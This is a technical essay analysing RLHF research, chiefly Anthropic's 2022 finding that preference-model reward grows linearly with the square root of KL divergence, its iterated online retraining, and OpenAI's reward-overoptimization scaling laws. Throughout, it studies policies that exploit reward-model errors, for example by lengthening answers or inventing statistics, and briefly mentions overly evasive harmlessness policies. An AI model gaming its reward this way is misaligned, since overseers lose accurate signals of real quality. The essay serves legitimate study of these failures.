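Bai and colleagues found a similar relation in the rejection-sampling analysis by Stiennon and colleagues. As Bai and colleagues describe it, that analysis drew N samples, averaged the reward of the best k, and plotted the average against ln(N/k). A policy that gives only responses in the top k/N of the initial distribution has a KL divergence of ln(N/k) from that distribution, because each of those responses becomes N/k times as likely as before. Bai and colleagues applied the same formula to best-of-64 sampling, but there it overstates the divergence because the best of 64 random draws sometimes falls outside the top 64th.

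They suggested from this resemblance that reinforcement learning may change a policy in much the same way as picking the best of many samples from the initial policy. Such selection gives a nearly straight line if the scores of the initial policy's responses are normally distributed. With a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, the best of 2 samples scores 0.56 on average, the best of 8 scores 1.42 and the best of 64 scores 2.34. Dividing these scores by d gives 1.28, 1.30 and 1.32.

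Best-of-64 sampling changes a policy substantially, since it discards 63 of every 64 responses. Reward plotted against the square root of KL divergence still forms an almost straight line because of the shape of the score distribution. The straight lines in Anthropic's plots are therefore compatible with the small-change argument, but such lines can also occur when the change is large.

The comparison works less well for the amount of reward gained. Stiennon and colleagues had already found that a PPO policy moves further from its starting point than a best-of-n policy with the same average reward. The KL divergence of their best-of-n policies ranged from 1.2 to 5.2 nats, and that of their PPO policies from 1.8 to 19. Gao and colleagues saw the same difference and concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much two methods have optimized.

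The gap persists with newer algorithms. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) calculated the highest reward any policy could reach at a given KL divergence, for one safety task and one summarization task. Best-of-n sampling came close to that limit, while PPO and two of its successors fell well short.

Rejection sampling also can't reach the KL divergences that reinforcement learning does. A divergence of 30 nats would take about 30 trillion samples per prompt, so nobody could in practice reproduce what a policy has learned at that divergence by sampling from the initial policy and keeping the best sample. The similar shape of the two methods' curves is weak evidence that they produce similar policies.

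### Four conjectures

Bai and colleagues thought the relation was striking enough to deserve further study. They suggested several possible uses for it, which they labelled as conjectures and did not test.

The most practical use of the linear relation would be to predict the result of an expensive training run from a cheap one. If the lines for different policy sizes are parallel, a small policy's run gives the slope, and the large policy's score before training gives the starting point. For example, if a small policy gains 0.5 units of reward per unit of d, the square root of the KL divergence, and a large one starts at 1.0, the large policy should reach 4.0 at d = 6. Bai and colleagues thought that parallel lines also explained why RLHF improved models of different sizes by similar amounts in their crowdworker comparisons. That explanation also requires the policies to reach similar values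 of d.

By the slope formula, the lines are parallel only if ρσ is the same at every policy size. If a larger policy's responses are more consistent in quality, σ is smaller and its line should be flatter. Gao and colleagues found something like this when they trained policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. The larger policy gained less true reward before its peak, and presumably less proxy reward too, since the gap between the two rewards was almost the same for both sizes. They tried only two policy sizes, but the result counts against using a small policy's slope for a larger one without checking it. Anthropic's unstable runs also came from small policies.

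Bai and colleagues also conjectured about whether RLHF teaches a model new skills or only makes it more likely to do some of the things it could already do. They called this question "subtle, perhaps ill-defined", and proposed to make it sharper by treating the region where reward stays linear in d as the region of existing behaviour. They hoped that this might help to reveal unexpected behaviour during training.

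The shape of the curve probably cannot show whether training created a new capability or drew out an existing one. In the example with a good response that starts at 1 percent, reward departs from a straight line almost immediately, though the policy learns nothing new. Later researchers have mostly asked how hard it would be to get the behaviour out of the untrained model. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) propose basing the distinction on what a model can practically produce with limited sampling and search. They argue that training that stays close to the base model mainly reweights behaviour the model could already produce within those limits.

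The results with forced openings favour the view that training selects among behaviours the model already has, as does the Qwen team's finding that reinforcement learning mostly moved probability among tokens that were already plausible. But *KARL* (2026) reports that an agent trained by reinforcement learning did better in two attempts than its base model did in sixteen. Sixteen attempts could still miss problems that the base model can occasionally solve, since a model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time will fail all sixteen attempts 85 percent of the time.

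*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a behaviour that a small model produced about 0.5 percent of the time. Rewarding only complete success failed to teach it, but rewarding partial progress raised the rate to nearly 50 percent. The paper presents this as evidence against the selection view, but a behaviour that appears once in 200 samples was arguably within the model's abilities already. Going from 0.5 to 50 percent can require as little as 2 nats of KL divergence, so KL divergence is a poor measure of how much a policy's abilities have changed.

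Bai and colleagues also guessed that the line might be an upper bound on the reward a policy can reach at a given KL divergence. In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024), Mroueh proved a square-root bound for rewards whose extreme values are rare enough under the initial policy.

The last conjecture was that the linear relation might hold over a wider range if d were replaced by a geodesic length in the Fisher geometry. The Fisher metric measures distance between nearby probability distributions, and is defined so that the KL divergence of a small step is half the square of its length. A geodesic is the shortest path between two distributions, and its length is the sum of the lengths of many small steps along it. For small changes this length is √2 times d, so replacing d would affect the linear relation only for larger changes.

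In the two-response example, replacing d with the geodesic length makes the relation less linear. The gain in reward is half the sine of the length, so by the time the good response reaches 90 percent probability, the gain per unit of length has fallen by 14 percent from its initial value, compared with 7 percent per unit of d. More generally, if the path may pass through any distribution over responses, no two distributions are more than π apart, so the length barely increases once a policy has little overlap with its starting point. For the conjecture to be useful, the path would have to run only through policies that the network can represent, and that length is much harder to calculate.

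Lin, Fang and Yan (2026), in *Steepest Paths First*, later used the Fisher metric to find the directions in which a small model's output was most sensitive to changes in its weights, before any reinforcement learning. They then trained the model on mathematics problems for 40 steps. The part of the weight change along six of those directions reproduced about 60 percent of the gain in accuracy. They attribute this share to the release of habits the model already had. Most of the rest came from changes spread thinly over other directions. After about 20 steps the balance shifted towards those other directions, so in this case training did not follow the single fixed direction that the small-change derivation assumes.

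## Five weeks of retraining on fresh comparisons

Bai and colleagues thought their preference models became less reliable at high scores because they had seen too few high-scoring responses. The largest source of comparisons was the context-distilled model, which wrote mostly ordinary answers. A preference model trained on these has little chance to learn what separates a good answer from an excellent one, but reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards answers that the model can't score reliably without this distinction. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, gives the same explanation for why reward models match human preferences less well as training goes on.

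Collecting more comparisons from the same model would be a slow way to fix this. If one response in twenty is excellent, only one pair in 400 contains two excellent responses, so 44,000 comparisons would include about 110 such pairs. Pairs of unequal quality are a poor substitute. Under the logistic formula, the information one comparison gives about a score gap is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that people choose the higher-scoring response. This is 0.25 for an evenly matched pair but 0.045 for a pair three units apart, because nearly everyone makes the same choice.

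To solve this, the team had its best policies write the responses for people to compare. A policy trained to score highly should produce many high-scoring responses, and people's judgments of them should improve the next preference model in that range. Bai and colleagues called this iterated online RLHF.

### The weekly procedure

Each round had five steps:

1. Put the best policy so far into the interface that the crowdworkers used.
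2. Collect the workers' comparisons of its responses.
3. Add these comparisons to all the earlier ones.
4. Train new preference models on the combined data.
5. Train new policies against those preference models, starting again from the context-distilled model.

The team repeated this roughly once a week for about five weeks.

The word "online" is misleading here because in machine learning it usually describes a model that keeps learning as data arrives, and Anthropic's models did not change while workers talked to them. The team trained new preference models and policies "from scratch" in every round, which presumably means from the same pretrained language models, since repeating the pretraining every week would have been far too expensive.

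Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 system was closer to the usual meaning, because they replaced the reward model while one policy kept training. Their schedule required three quarters of the labels beyond the initial batch by the halfway point of training, and training paused whenever the labelers fell behind. A bug in the data collection, the reward model or the reinforcement learning could stop the whole process. With separate weekly stages, a team can check the new comparisons or repeat a failed run without disturbing the other stages.

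Starting again also means a new policy doesn't inherit tricks the last one learned for exploiting an older preference model, but it requires repeating all the reinforcement learning each time. Bai and colleagues didn't try updating a single preference model or policy continuously, so their results can't show which approach works better.

Each week added little new data. The online tranche contains 22,000 comparisons, an average of about 4,400 a week from roughly 1,100 conversations. That is about 3 percent of the 140,000 comparisons already in the static dataset.

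Trained policies were also more practical than rejection sampling for producing good responses. With rejection sampling, the system usually had to generate and score 16 responses before showing the best one. Workers complained that this was slow, and Anthropic raised their pay to compensate. Trained policies can also move much further from the initial policy than best-of-16 sampling.

However, RLHF tends to lower a policy's entropy, which makes its responses to a given prompt more alike. If one policy supplied all the new comparisons, the next preference model would learn about a narrow range of responses and might misjudge others. Little in Anthropic's training counteracted the loss of entropy, since the team gave no entropy bonus and used a tiny KL penalty.

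The team therefore often deployed several policies at once, taken from different points in training and from different rounds. Some had also trained on different mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness data. The team could then see whether newer policies were beating older ones, and it added the comparisons between models to the training data. Bai and colleagues described the approach as only a partial solution to the loss of diversity, and they did not report how much diversity it preserved.

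### What happened to the data

To see whether the new responses were better, the team scored held-out helpfulness data from each tranche with its final preference model, trained on all three. Scores rose from the base tranche to the rejection-sampling tranche and again to the online tranche. The two later tranches also had many more responses in the upper tail of the scores than the base tranche.

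This fits the plan, but the final preference model, which gave the scores, was not an independent check. The policies that wrote the online responses had been trained to score well under earlier preference models, which shared most of their data with the final one. Some of the higher scores could therefore come from responses that exploit errors common to all these models.

Anthropic hired professional writers to compose conversations with an ideal assistant, then had its final policies answer the same prompts. The final preference model typically scored the policies' responses above the writers' own, but Bai and colleagues thought this might largely reflect overfitting. Crowdworkers saw less of a difference, preferring the helpful and harmless policy to the writers 56 percent of the time and the policy trained only for helpfulness 51 percent of the time. The researchers also considered many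 of the writers' prompts easy.

The final preference model was less accurate on the newer comparisons. It chose the same response as the crowdworkers in 74 percent of held-out comparisons from the base tranche, 70 percent from the rejection-sampling tranche and 67 percent from the online tranche. Bai and colleagues concluded that better responses are harder to tell apart, which made them optimistic that online training would outperform rejection sampling in the long run.

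The two responses in a typical online pair may have been closer in quality, which may also explain the earlier drop in accuracy at high scores. If a perfectly calibrated model gave every pair in a tranche the same score gap, accuracies of 74, 70 and 67 percent would correspond to gaps of 1.05, 0.85 and 0.71 units. The preference model had also seen fewer examples from the online tranche than from either of the others.

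A more useful test would compare the final preference model with one trained only on static data, using the online comparisons. If fresh comparisons make preference models more accurate on high-scoring responses, the final model should do better on those responses. Bai and colleagues did not report this test. They showed that the new data contained more high-scoring responses and that people liked the resulting policies, but they did not directly test whether the preference models had become better calibrated.

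### Comparing the retrained models with the static ones

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the online policies to policies trained on the static dataset. Bai and colleagues also judged, from a very rough comparison across different experiments, that the online policies were at least as good as best-of-64 sampling from the context-distilled model.

The online policies had advantages besides fresher data. Their dataset was about 20 percent larger. PPO made four passes over each batch of sampled responses instead of one, which tends to make training more stable. The preference model could also process 2,048 tokens of conversation instead of 1,024.

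The additional data probably mattered least. By the team's formula for preference-model accuracy, 20 percent more comparisons should add 0.015 × ln 1.2, or about 0.3 of a percentage point. The changes to the training settings are harder to rule out because the paper doesn't show how much each one contributed.

To rule out both explanations, the team ran a controlled experiment with two 52-billion-parameter policies. One used a preference model trained on the base tranche's 44,000 helpfulness comparisons, and the other used a preference model trained on an even mixture of the base, rejection-sampling and online tranches, about 15,000 comparisons from each. The total number of comparisons and all the settings were the same, and both runs covered only helpfulness. Crowdworkers compared snapshots from the two runs and clearly preferred the policy from the mixture run.

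This is good evidence that the composition of the data mattered. Bai and colleagues wrote that it "demonstrates that online training works", but the experiment supports that conclusion less firmly, because the mixture differed from the base data in several ways.

A third of the mixture, 15,000 comparisons, came from rejection sampling, which needs no trained policy or weekly rounds. These comparisons might have produced much of the improvement. Another run, with 22,000 comparisons from the base tranche and 22,000 from rejection sampling, would have shown how much the online data added. The earlier comparison with static policies partly addresses this question, because the static dataset also included the rejection-sampling tranche, but it has the problems that the controlled run was meant to remove. Together, the two results make it likely that online data helped, though neither isolates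 its contribution.

Bai and colleagues thought that the crowdworkers' work had probably improved during the project too, so the later comparisons may have contained better judgments as well as better responses. Equalizing the number of comparisons doesn't control for this. The researchers also noted a possible opposite effect, since they discouraged repetition and experienced workers may have drifted towards more esoteric conversations.

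Workers' requests may have changed as well. Partway through the project, Anthropic sent its regular workers suggestions for more advanced tasks, such as asking for a summary in exactly two bullet points or asking the model questions about a long document. Each policy in the controlled experiment was trained on prompts from its own set of comparisons, plus some written by a model. If later conversations were more demanding, the policy trained on the mixture had practice with harder requests that the other policy lacked.

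Some of the online data also included human writing. During that phase, workers hired through the freelance site Upwork could edit one of the model's responses, and the team then stored a comparison between the edited and original versions. These comparisons made up less than 10 percent of the online data, so at most about 1,500 of the mixture's 44,000 comparisons. That is probably too few to explain the whole result, but an edited response may be better than anything the policy would have written.

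### Repeated rounds or simply better responses?

Even if the online data caused the improvement, the controlled run can't show that repeating the cycle was necessary, because it pooled comparisons from all the rounds. The team might have done equally well by training one good policy, collecting 22,000 comparisons of its responses and retraining once.

Later work on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model, makes this alternative plausible. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) varied the quality of the preferred and rejected responses separately. Better preferred responses consistently improved the trained model, while changing the quality of the rejected ones made little difference. Better preferred responses also helped when the quality gap between preferred and rejected responses stayed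 the same. That case resembles the change from Anthropic's base tranche to its later ones, where both responses in a pair tended to be better.

But good responses help in different ways under the two methods. DPO raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, so a policy can learn directly from a good example. Pan and colleagues found that a simplified online version, with fixed high-quality preferred responses and freshly generated rejected ones, essentially reduces to imitating the preferred responses. Anthropic's policies never trained on the responses that workers chose, which could affect a policy only through the preference model or as earlier turns in a prompt. The DPO results show that better samples can be enough in a related method, but they don't establish that better samples were enough in Anthropic's experiments.

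In theory, fresh rounds might also matter because new human comparisons add information about human preferences. Every PPO run already generates new responses, but *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) points out that scoring them adds no such information, because the scores come from a reward model trained on the old data. For example, if the preference model wrongly rewards invented statistics, a policy can learn to include them. If workers then reject those answers, the next preference model can learn to score them lower.

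Correcting that error may lead the next policy to another one that the first policy's responses never revealed. A second round of comparisons could catch this new error, which a single large batch would miss. This is a good argument for repetition, but testing it would require comparing several small rounds with one large round at the same total number of labels, which the 2022 experiment did not do.

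*RLHF Workflow* (2024), which describes an openly available version of the procedure, credits Anthropic and Meta's Llama 2 project with showing that online iteration can significantly improve a model. It also notes that outside researchers lacked full access to the data, models and training details. Anthropic released its helpfulness comparisons, but outsiders could not rerun the experiment with its 52-billion-parameter models.

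### Predicted and measured Elo

Even after retraining, the preference model overestimated how much the policies trained against it had improved. The team asked crowdworkers to compare snapshots of the final online policies taken during training. The workers' comparisons showed considerable improvement, but much less than the preference model had predicted.

To find out why, Bai and colleagues calculated Elo scores in four ways:

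| Measurement | Conversations used | How it compares the snapshots |
|---|---|---|
| Naive prediction | Held-out prompts | Average preference-model score, converted to Elo |
| Mean score on crowdworker data | Workers' live conversations | Average preference-model score, converted to Elo |
| Preference-model ranking | Workers' live conversations | The preference model picks a winner at each turn |
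| Crowdworker preferences | Workers' live conversations | The workers pick a winner at each turn |

Each row changes one thing from the row above, so the differences between neighbouring rows break the total gap into parts.

The paper attributes "a significant proportion" of the discrepancy to the move from held-out prompts to live conversations, but doesn't give a percentage. With a held-out prompt, the policy writes only the last response in a conversation that other models have shaped. In a live test, the two snapshots being compared write all of the assistant's turns and the worker reacts to what they write, so the conversations can soon become quite different from those used in training.

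The same preference model predicted less improvement when it scored the live conversations, so its scores partly reflected a real difference between the two settings. This part of the gap therefore doesn't show that the preference model was wrong. More comparisons might not close it if the policies still trained on single responses. The team planned to train policies over several turns, which would require another model to play the human.

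Using the preference model's choice of winner instead of its average scores made little difference to the predictions. The researchers wanted to know whether the model ranked responses correctly but exaggerated the differences in quality between them. If that had been the main problem, counting only its choices should have brought the predictions much closer to the workers' preferences.

The rest of the gap lies between the preference model's choices and the workers' choices on the same conversations. Errors in the preference model would contribute to it, including errors the policy had learned to exploit. But a gap can appear even if the preference model is perfectly calibrated, because it always picks the higher-scoring response, while people sometimes pick the other one.

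For example, suppose snapshot A scores 1.5 units higher than snapshot B in three quarters of turns and 0.5 lower in the rest. A's average lead is one unit, or 174 Elo points. The preference model scores A higher in 75 percent of turns, which corresponds to a lead of 191 points. If its scores are perfectly calibrated, workers will pick A about 71 percent of the time, which corresponds to a lead of only 154 points. The average-score and ranking measurements roughly agree, but even with perfect calibration both overestimate the Elo lead implied by workers' choices.

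The unexplained part of the gap therefore does not directly measure how much the policies exploited the preference model. Some exploitation is still reasonable to expect, because the final policy trained against a preference model that had learned from earlier policies' responses. People's comparisons of the final policy's responses could improve only the next preference model, and the policy trained against that model would again shift away from the responses it had learned from.

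Bai and colleagues reported this breakdown only for their final online models, so readers cannot tell whether retraining had been narrowing the gap.

### No new red-teaming comparisons

The online tranche contained no red-teaming data, so the experiment tested retraining only for helpfulness. Anthropic trained the final helpful and harmless policy against a preference model that had learned from red-teaming comparisons, but these all came from the static dataset, so the policy's harmlessness is not evidence of whether fresh red-teaming data would help.

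During that policy's training, the team checked how often it gave a higher average log probability per token to the better response in a held-out comparison. This rate didn't seem to improve on harmlessness comparisons. The team suspected they had used too large a share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning.

The harmlessness data also had too few high-scoring examples, as the evasive policies had shown. Bai and colleagues considered collecting more of the same comparisons, but a flat refusal is hard to improve on if it counts as the least harmful response, so weekly rounds might only have produced more refusals. They planned instead to have workers choose the best response to a harmful request. They noted that the instructions for this task would need to be clearer, because workers in an early trial had found it confusing to provoke bad behaviour while rewarding good behaviour.

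## October 2022: overoptimization measured against a known true reward

Anthropic's straight lines showed a preference model's score rather than true quality, because measuring true quality would have taken too many human comparisons. Nearby snapshots of a policy often differ only slightly, so each point needs many labels, and fitting a curve takes many points. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the human judges with a model. In their paper, published on 19 October 2022, the "true" reward is the output of one large, fixed reward model, which can score any response at almost no cost.

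### A reward model in place of people

The gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to train GPT-3 to follow written instructions. The experiment had five steps:

1. The initial policy, usually a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model fine-tuned on human demonstrations, wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts.
2. The gold model scored both responses in each pair, and the team marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. This gave 100,000 synthetic comparisons, of which the team set aside 10,000 for validation.
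3. Proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters trained on the other 90,000.
4. The team optimized the policy against one of the proxies, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty.
5. The gold model scored the resulting responses.

The response with the higher gold score always won, so the labels contained no noise. Gao and colleagues also tried drawing labels at random, with probabilities based on the score gap, but the results were noisier. After the experiments, they shifted all the scores so that the initial policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one. They also rescaled the proxies' scores, because labels that don't reflect how close a comparison was produce poorly calibrated reward models.

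One of the paper's examples applies best-of-n sampling to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", using a 12-million-parameter proxy to rank the responses. The best of 10 responses is "A sponge", which has a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 is about a tornado full of sharp debris. Its proxy score is higher, at 0.90, but its gold score is −0.34. The best of 30,000 is about potholes, and its gold score is 0.55, higher than the correct answer's.

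Results for one prompt are much more erratic than averages over many, but the pothole's score illustrates that the gold model is a reward model with errors of its own. The experiments measure how far optimization against a proxy departs from the gold model's scores, whether or not people would agree with those scores.

### Two formulas and their peaks

As optimization continued, gold reward rose, levelled off and then fell. Gao and colleagues tried various formulas and settled on one for each method:

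best-of-n sampling: R = d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b ln d)

R is the gain in gold reward over the initial policy, and d is again the square root of the KL divergence. The constants a and b take different values for the two methods and depend on the reward model. (The paper calls them α and β.)

For best-of-n, the slope of the gold reward curve is a − 2bd, so gold reward peaks at d = a/2b, where R = a²/4b. (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives a/2b as the maximum score.) The peak is half as high as gold reward would be at that distance if it had kept rising at its initial slope, a. At twice the peak distance, gold reward is back to zero, so the selected responses are no better than the initial policy's average.

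For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b − b ln d, which is zero at d = e^(a/b − 1). At that point a − b ln d equals b, so the peak reward is b times the peak distance. Gold reward returns to zero at e (about 2.7) times the peak distance, so it declines more gradually than for best-of-n.

The position of this second peak depends strongly on b. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, which are illustrative values and not the paper's, the peak is at d = 7.4 and the gold reward there is 1.5. Reducing b by a quarter, to 0.15, moves the peak to d = 20 and doubles its height to 3.0. A modest improvement in a reward model could therefore allow much more optimization. For the same reason, a modest error in estimating b would put the predicted peak far from the real one.

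### How well the formulas held up

The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results accurately. This is strong evidence against simple overfitting, though the test was limited because using sixty times as many samples only extended d from 2.4 to 3.2.

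The distances are less certain at large n, because the team calculated them from the standard formula, which is the upper bound that Beirami and colleagues analysed. For a prompt with a likely short answer, such as the riddle, 60,000 samples will contain many copies of that answer, so the true divergence may be well below 10 nats.

The evidence for the reinforcement-learning formula is weaker than for the best-of-n formula. Gao and colleagues fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to the early part of their runs and checked it against the later part, but they described only the best-of-n result as an advance prediction.

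They also acknowledged that the formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite because −ln d grows without limit as d shrinks. Replacing ln d with ln(1 + d) makes the slope finite, but the resulting formula extrapolated much worse. A power law, d(a − bd^γ), also has a finite slope, but it needs a third constant, and γ was so small in the best fits that the curve was nearly the same as the logarithmic one.

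This failure matters for the comparison with Anthropic's paper because Bai and colleagues' argument about small changes applies where d is small and requires a finite slope there. The October formula therefore can't confirm or refute that argument. The formula is also implausible near zero for another reason. The team found that it could use the same a for reward models of every size and vary only b. At d = 1 the logarithm is zero and R = a, so the formula predicts the same gold reward for every reward model at a divergence of one nat. At shorter distances it predicts the highest gold reward for the reward models with the largest b, which have the lowest gold reward at distances above 1.

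### What a and b might mean

Gao and colleagues connected the two constants with different versions of Goodhart's law. In the version called regressional, the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and choosing high proxy scores partly means choosing lucky noise. If both are normally distributed, the expected share of a proxy gain that is real is

variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of noise)

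If the noise has a third of the variance of the true reward, three quarters of any gain in proxy reward is a gain in true reward. That share stays the same however far the optimization goes, so true reward would rise more slowly than proxy reward but would never fall. It did fall, so something besides this kind of noise must have been involved.

The team thought that the decline, and hence b, came mostly from extremal Goodhart, in which optimization pushes responses outside the range the proxy was trained on. For example, if a reward model scores longer answers higher, a policy trained against it will keep lengthening its answers well past the point where this helps. The researchers had seen policies write very long answers in other InstructGPT experiments. On this view, a smaller b means a more robust reward model, while the difference between a and the slope of the proxy reward reflects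 noise.

The interpretation works better for best-of-n, where a is the initial slope of the gold curve. In the reinforcement-learning formula, a is just the gold reward at one nat, and measuring the divergence in bits would change its value to one that also depends on b. A reader of the team's forum post about the paper doubted that the two effects could be separated so neatly. Gao and colleagues replied that some of the regressional part could be separated, but agreed that the rest was "a bit blurry".

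### The straight line and the falling curve

The proxy scores in the October paper looked much like Anthropic's, apart from the bend at low KL divergence and a few outliers among the smallest reward models and datasets. When the team fitted its own formulas to the early proxy scores and extrapolated, the predictions were consistently too low. The team never found a satisfactory formula for proxy reward.

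Gold reward, by contrast, has no truly straight stretch, because both formulas curve downwards at every distance. The bend may be too slight to notice at first when b is small. With the illustrative values, gold reward per unit of d falls from 0.6 at d = 1 to 0.2 at the peak. Extending a straight line from the origin through the point at d = 1 would give an expected gain of 4.4 at the peak, but the formula gives 1.5.

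Bai and colleagues had suggested that the straight line could show how far a policy must move to reach a given reward. The October results limit this use to the proxy's score. Proxy reward kept rising roughly linearly after gold reward had peaked, so a straight line doesn't show that training is still helping. This fits Anthropic's finding that crowdworkers saw much less improvement in the final policies than the preference model had predicted.

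### Larger reward models, with the policy held fixed

Gao and colleagues tested the effect of reward-model size by varying only the size of the proxy, keeping the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the dataset at 90,000 comparisons. As the proxy grew, b fell smoothly for both methods, roughly linearly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. The trend was regular enough for them to predict the peak gold reward for different proxy sizes.

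This is the control that Anthropic's second scan lacked. The design also uses the gold model, which supplied the labels, in place of a test preference model trained on the other half of the data. Comparison with the gold model exposes errors that two proxies share, unless the gold model makes them too.

That condition is harder to meet for large proxies. All the models belonged to the GPT-3 family, and the proxies ranged from 1/2,000 to half the size of the gold model. For the 2023 conference version of the paper, Gao and colleagues added a warning that the synthetic method gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably gets worse as the proxy approaches the gold model's size. Some of the fall in b may therefore be due to the larger proxies' similarity to the gold model. Anthropic's comparison of its two scans had a similar bias.

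I would be surprised if this explained the whole trend, because the trend was smooth from the smallest proxies upwards, and most of the proxies were far smaller than the gold model.

The proxy reward models were also far smaller than Anthropic's largest preference model, which had 52 billion parameters. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect Anthropic claimed in 2022 than for its size at that scale.

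Larger reward models may be more robust to optimization mainly because they are more accurate. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust, whether they reached that loss with more parameters or more data, and they found weak evidence for this.

### The amount of comparison data

More comparisons also raised gold reward and reduced overoptimization, but the trends in a and b were less clean than those for reward-model size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same data barely helped. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave an average validation loss of 0.686, against 0.693 for guessing, and four passes gave 0.684. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

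Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied the missing formula for how peak gold reward depends on the amount of data. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-n sampling reached with n up to 8,192. This peak grew roughly as the square root of ln M, where M is the number of comparisons.

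This growth is very slow. On the fitted curve, going from 300,000 to 600,000 comparisons would add slightly less than a tenth of what going from 600 to 300,000 added. Their theory limits the gain in gold reward to an amount proportional to the square root of either ln M or the KL divergence, whichever is smaller. Once the divergence passes roughly ln M nats, further optimization can't help without more data.

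The experiments rule out growth in proportion to M or its square root, but they barely distinguish √(ln M) from ln M. For the smallest proxy, the two curves explained 99.2 and 99.0 percent of the variation, and with noisy labels ln M fitted slightly better. Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. Their smallest dataset covered two prompts and their largest a thousand, so the benefit of larger datasets may come from the variety of prompts as much as from the number of comparisons. They did not train any policies by reinforcement learning or use human judgments.

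### KL divergence as a measure of optimization

When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against KL divergence, each method produced a regular curve, but reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise gold reward and to lower it. Best-of-n only chooses among the initial policy's responses, whereas each step of reinforcement learning changes the policy that the previous step produced.

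The two methods looked more alike when the team plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy reward to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward eventually peaked higher. A divergence that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for another.

The team also varied the KL penalty, using a policy and a reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the policy's proxy reward but not its gold reward. It only made training settle at a smaller divergence, and stopping an unpenalized run early would have had the same effect. This gives some support to Bai and colleagues' suspicion that their tiny penalty was unnecessary, although a team that drops the penalty still has to decide when to stop training.

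In the forum discussion, a reader pointed out that runs with different proxy rewards at the same divergence must have produced different policies that the gold model happened to score alike. Gao and colleagues guessed that the penalized runs' extra training steps were responsible. They had seen the same pattern in other environments but not with some other training settings, and they were less confident in this result than in the rest of the paper. Even without a penalty, PPO slows the growth of the divergence by limiting each update. Gao and colleagues did not know why this seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

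### What the formula implies for repeated rounds

Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement-learning formula to estimate the benefit of iterated online RLHF, citing Anthropic's paper as the reason to prefer it. Suppose a policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. Each round covers d/k and adds

(d/k)(a − b ln(d/k))

Adding up k of these gives

R = d(a − b ln d + b ln k)

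The gain over one long round covering the same distance is b × d × ln k. Retraining offsets some of the loss that b describes but does not change a, so it should reduce extremal Goodhart but not regressional Goodhart.

The table uses the same illustrative values as before, a = 0.6 and b = 0.2.

| d | KL divergence (nats) | Gold reward, one round | Gold reward, four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
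| 4 | 16 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 15 | 225 | 0.9 | 5.0 |
| 29.6 | 876 | −2.3 | 5.9 |

The slope is zero at the new peak, d = k × e^(a/b − 1), where the gold reward is b times d. Four rounds therefore move the peak from d = 7.4 to d = 29.6 and raise the gold reward there from 1.5 to 5.9. Gold scores have a standard deviation of one, so the average response at the new peak would be 5.9 standard deviations above the initial policy's average. If scores were normally distributed, the initial policy would produce a response that good about once in 550 million attempts.

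The fourfold peak follows from the assumptions and does not depend on the logarithm. If each of k rounds repeats the same curve, and both distances and rewards add across rounds, any curve with a peak gives a combined peak k times as high and k times as far away.

One assumption is that a and b stay constant. For that to hold, each new reward model would have to be as reliable around the improved policy as the first was around the initial one, and further improvement would have to be just as easy to find. Anthropic's final preference model agreed with crowdworkers less often on the newer comparisons, which makes the assumption doubtful.

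The other assumption is that d adds up across rounds. The team based this on single runs, in which d grew at a roughly steady rate. But a new reward model may push the policy in a new direction. For small changes in unrelated directions, the squares of the distances add up instead, so four rounds of 7.4 would end at 14.8. The assumption fits Anthropic's procedure even less well. Each new policy started again from the context-distilled model, so distance did not build up across rounds, and any benefit had to come from a better reward model.

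The predicted benefit also comes from the part of the curve where the formula is least reliable. Shorter rounds keep the policy on the steep early section, and because the slope at zero is infinite, the predicted gain grows without limit as k increases. Gao and colleagues expected the result to fail beyond some number of rounds and left both assumptions for later experiments to check. Their calculation gives a reason to expect retraining to help, but it can't be used to estimate how much.

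### How much the April paper foreshadowed

Some of the October paper draws on Anthropic's paper. Gao and colleagues cited Bai and colleagues' section on the linear relation when they introduced d, and their 2023 version explicitly defines d "following" that section. They also compared their proxy curves with Anthropic's and thanked Jared Kaplan, one of Bai's co-authors, for discussion.

OpenAI had already begun the larger project. Its *Measuring Goodhart's law* appeared on 13 April 2022, one day after Anthropic's paper. It uses KL divergence to measure the amount of optimization and tracks how a true objective changes as a policy optimizes a proxy. It also explains how to estimate best-of-n results efficiently by drawing one large set of samples and averaging over all its subsets of size n, instead of drawing new samples for every n. The October experiments used this method.

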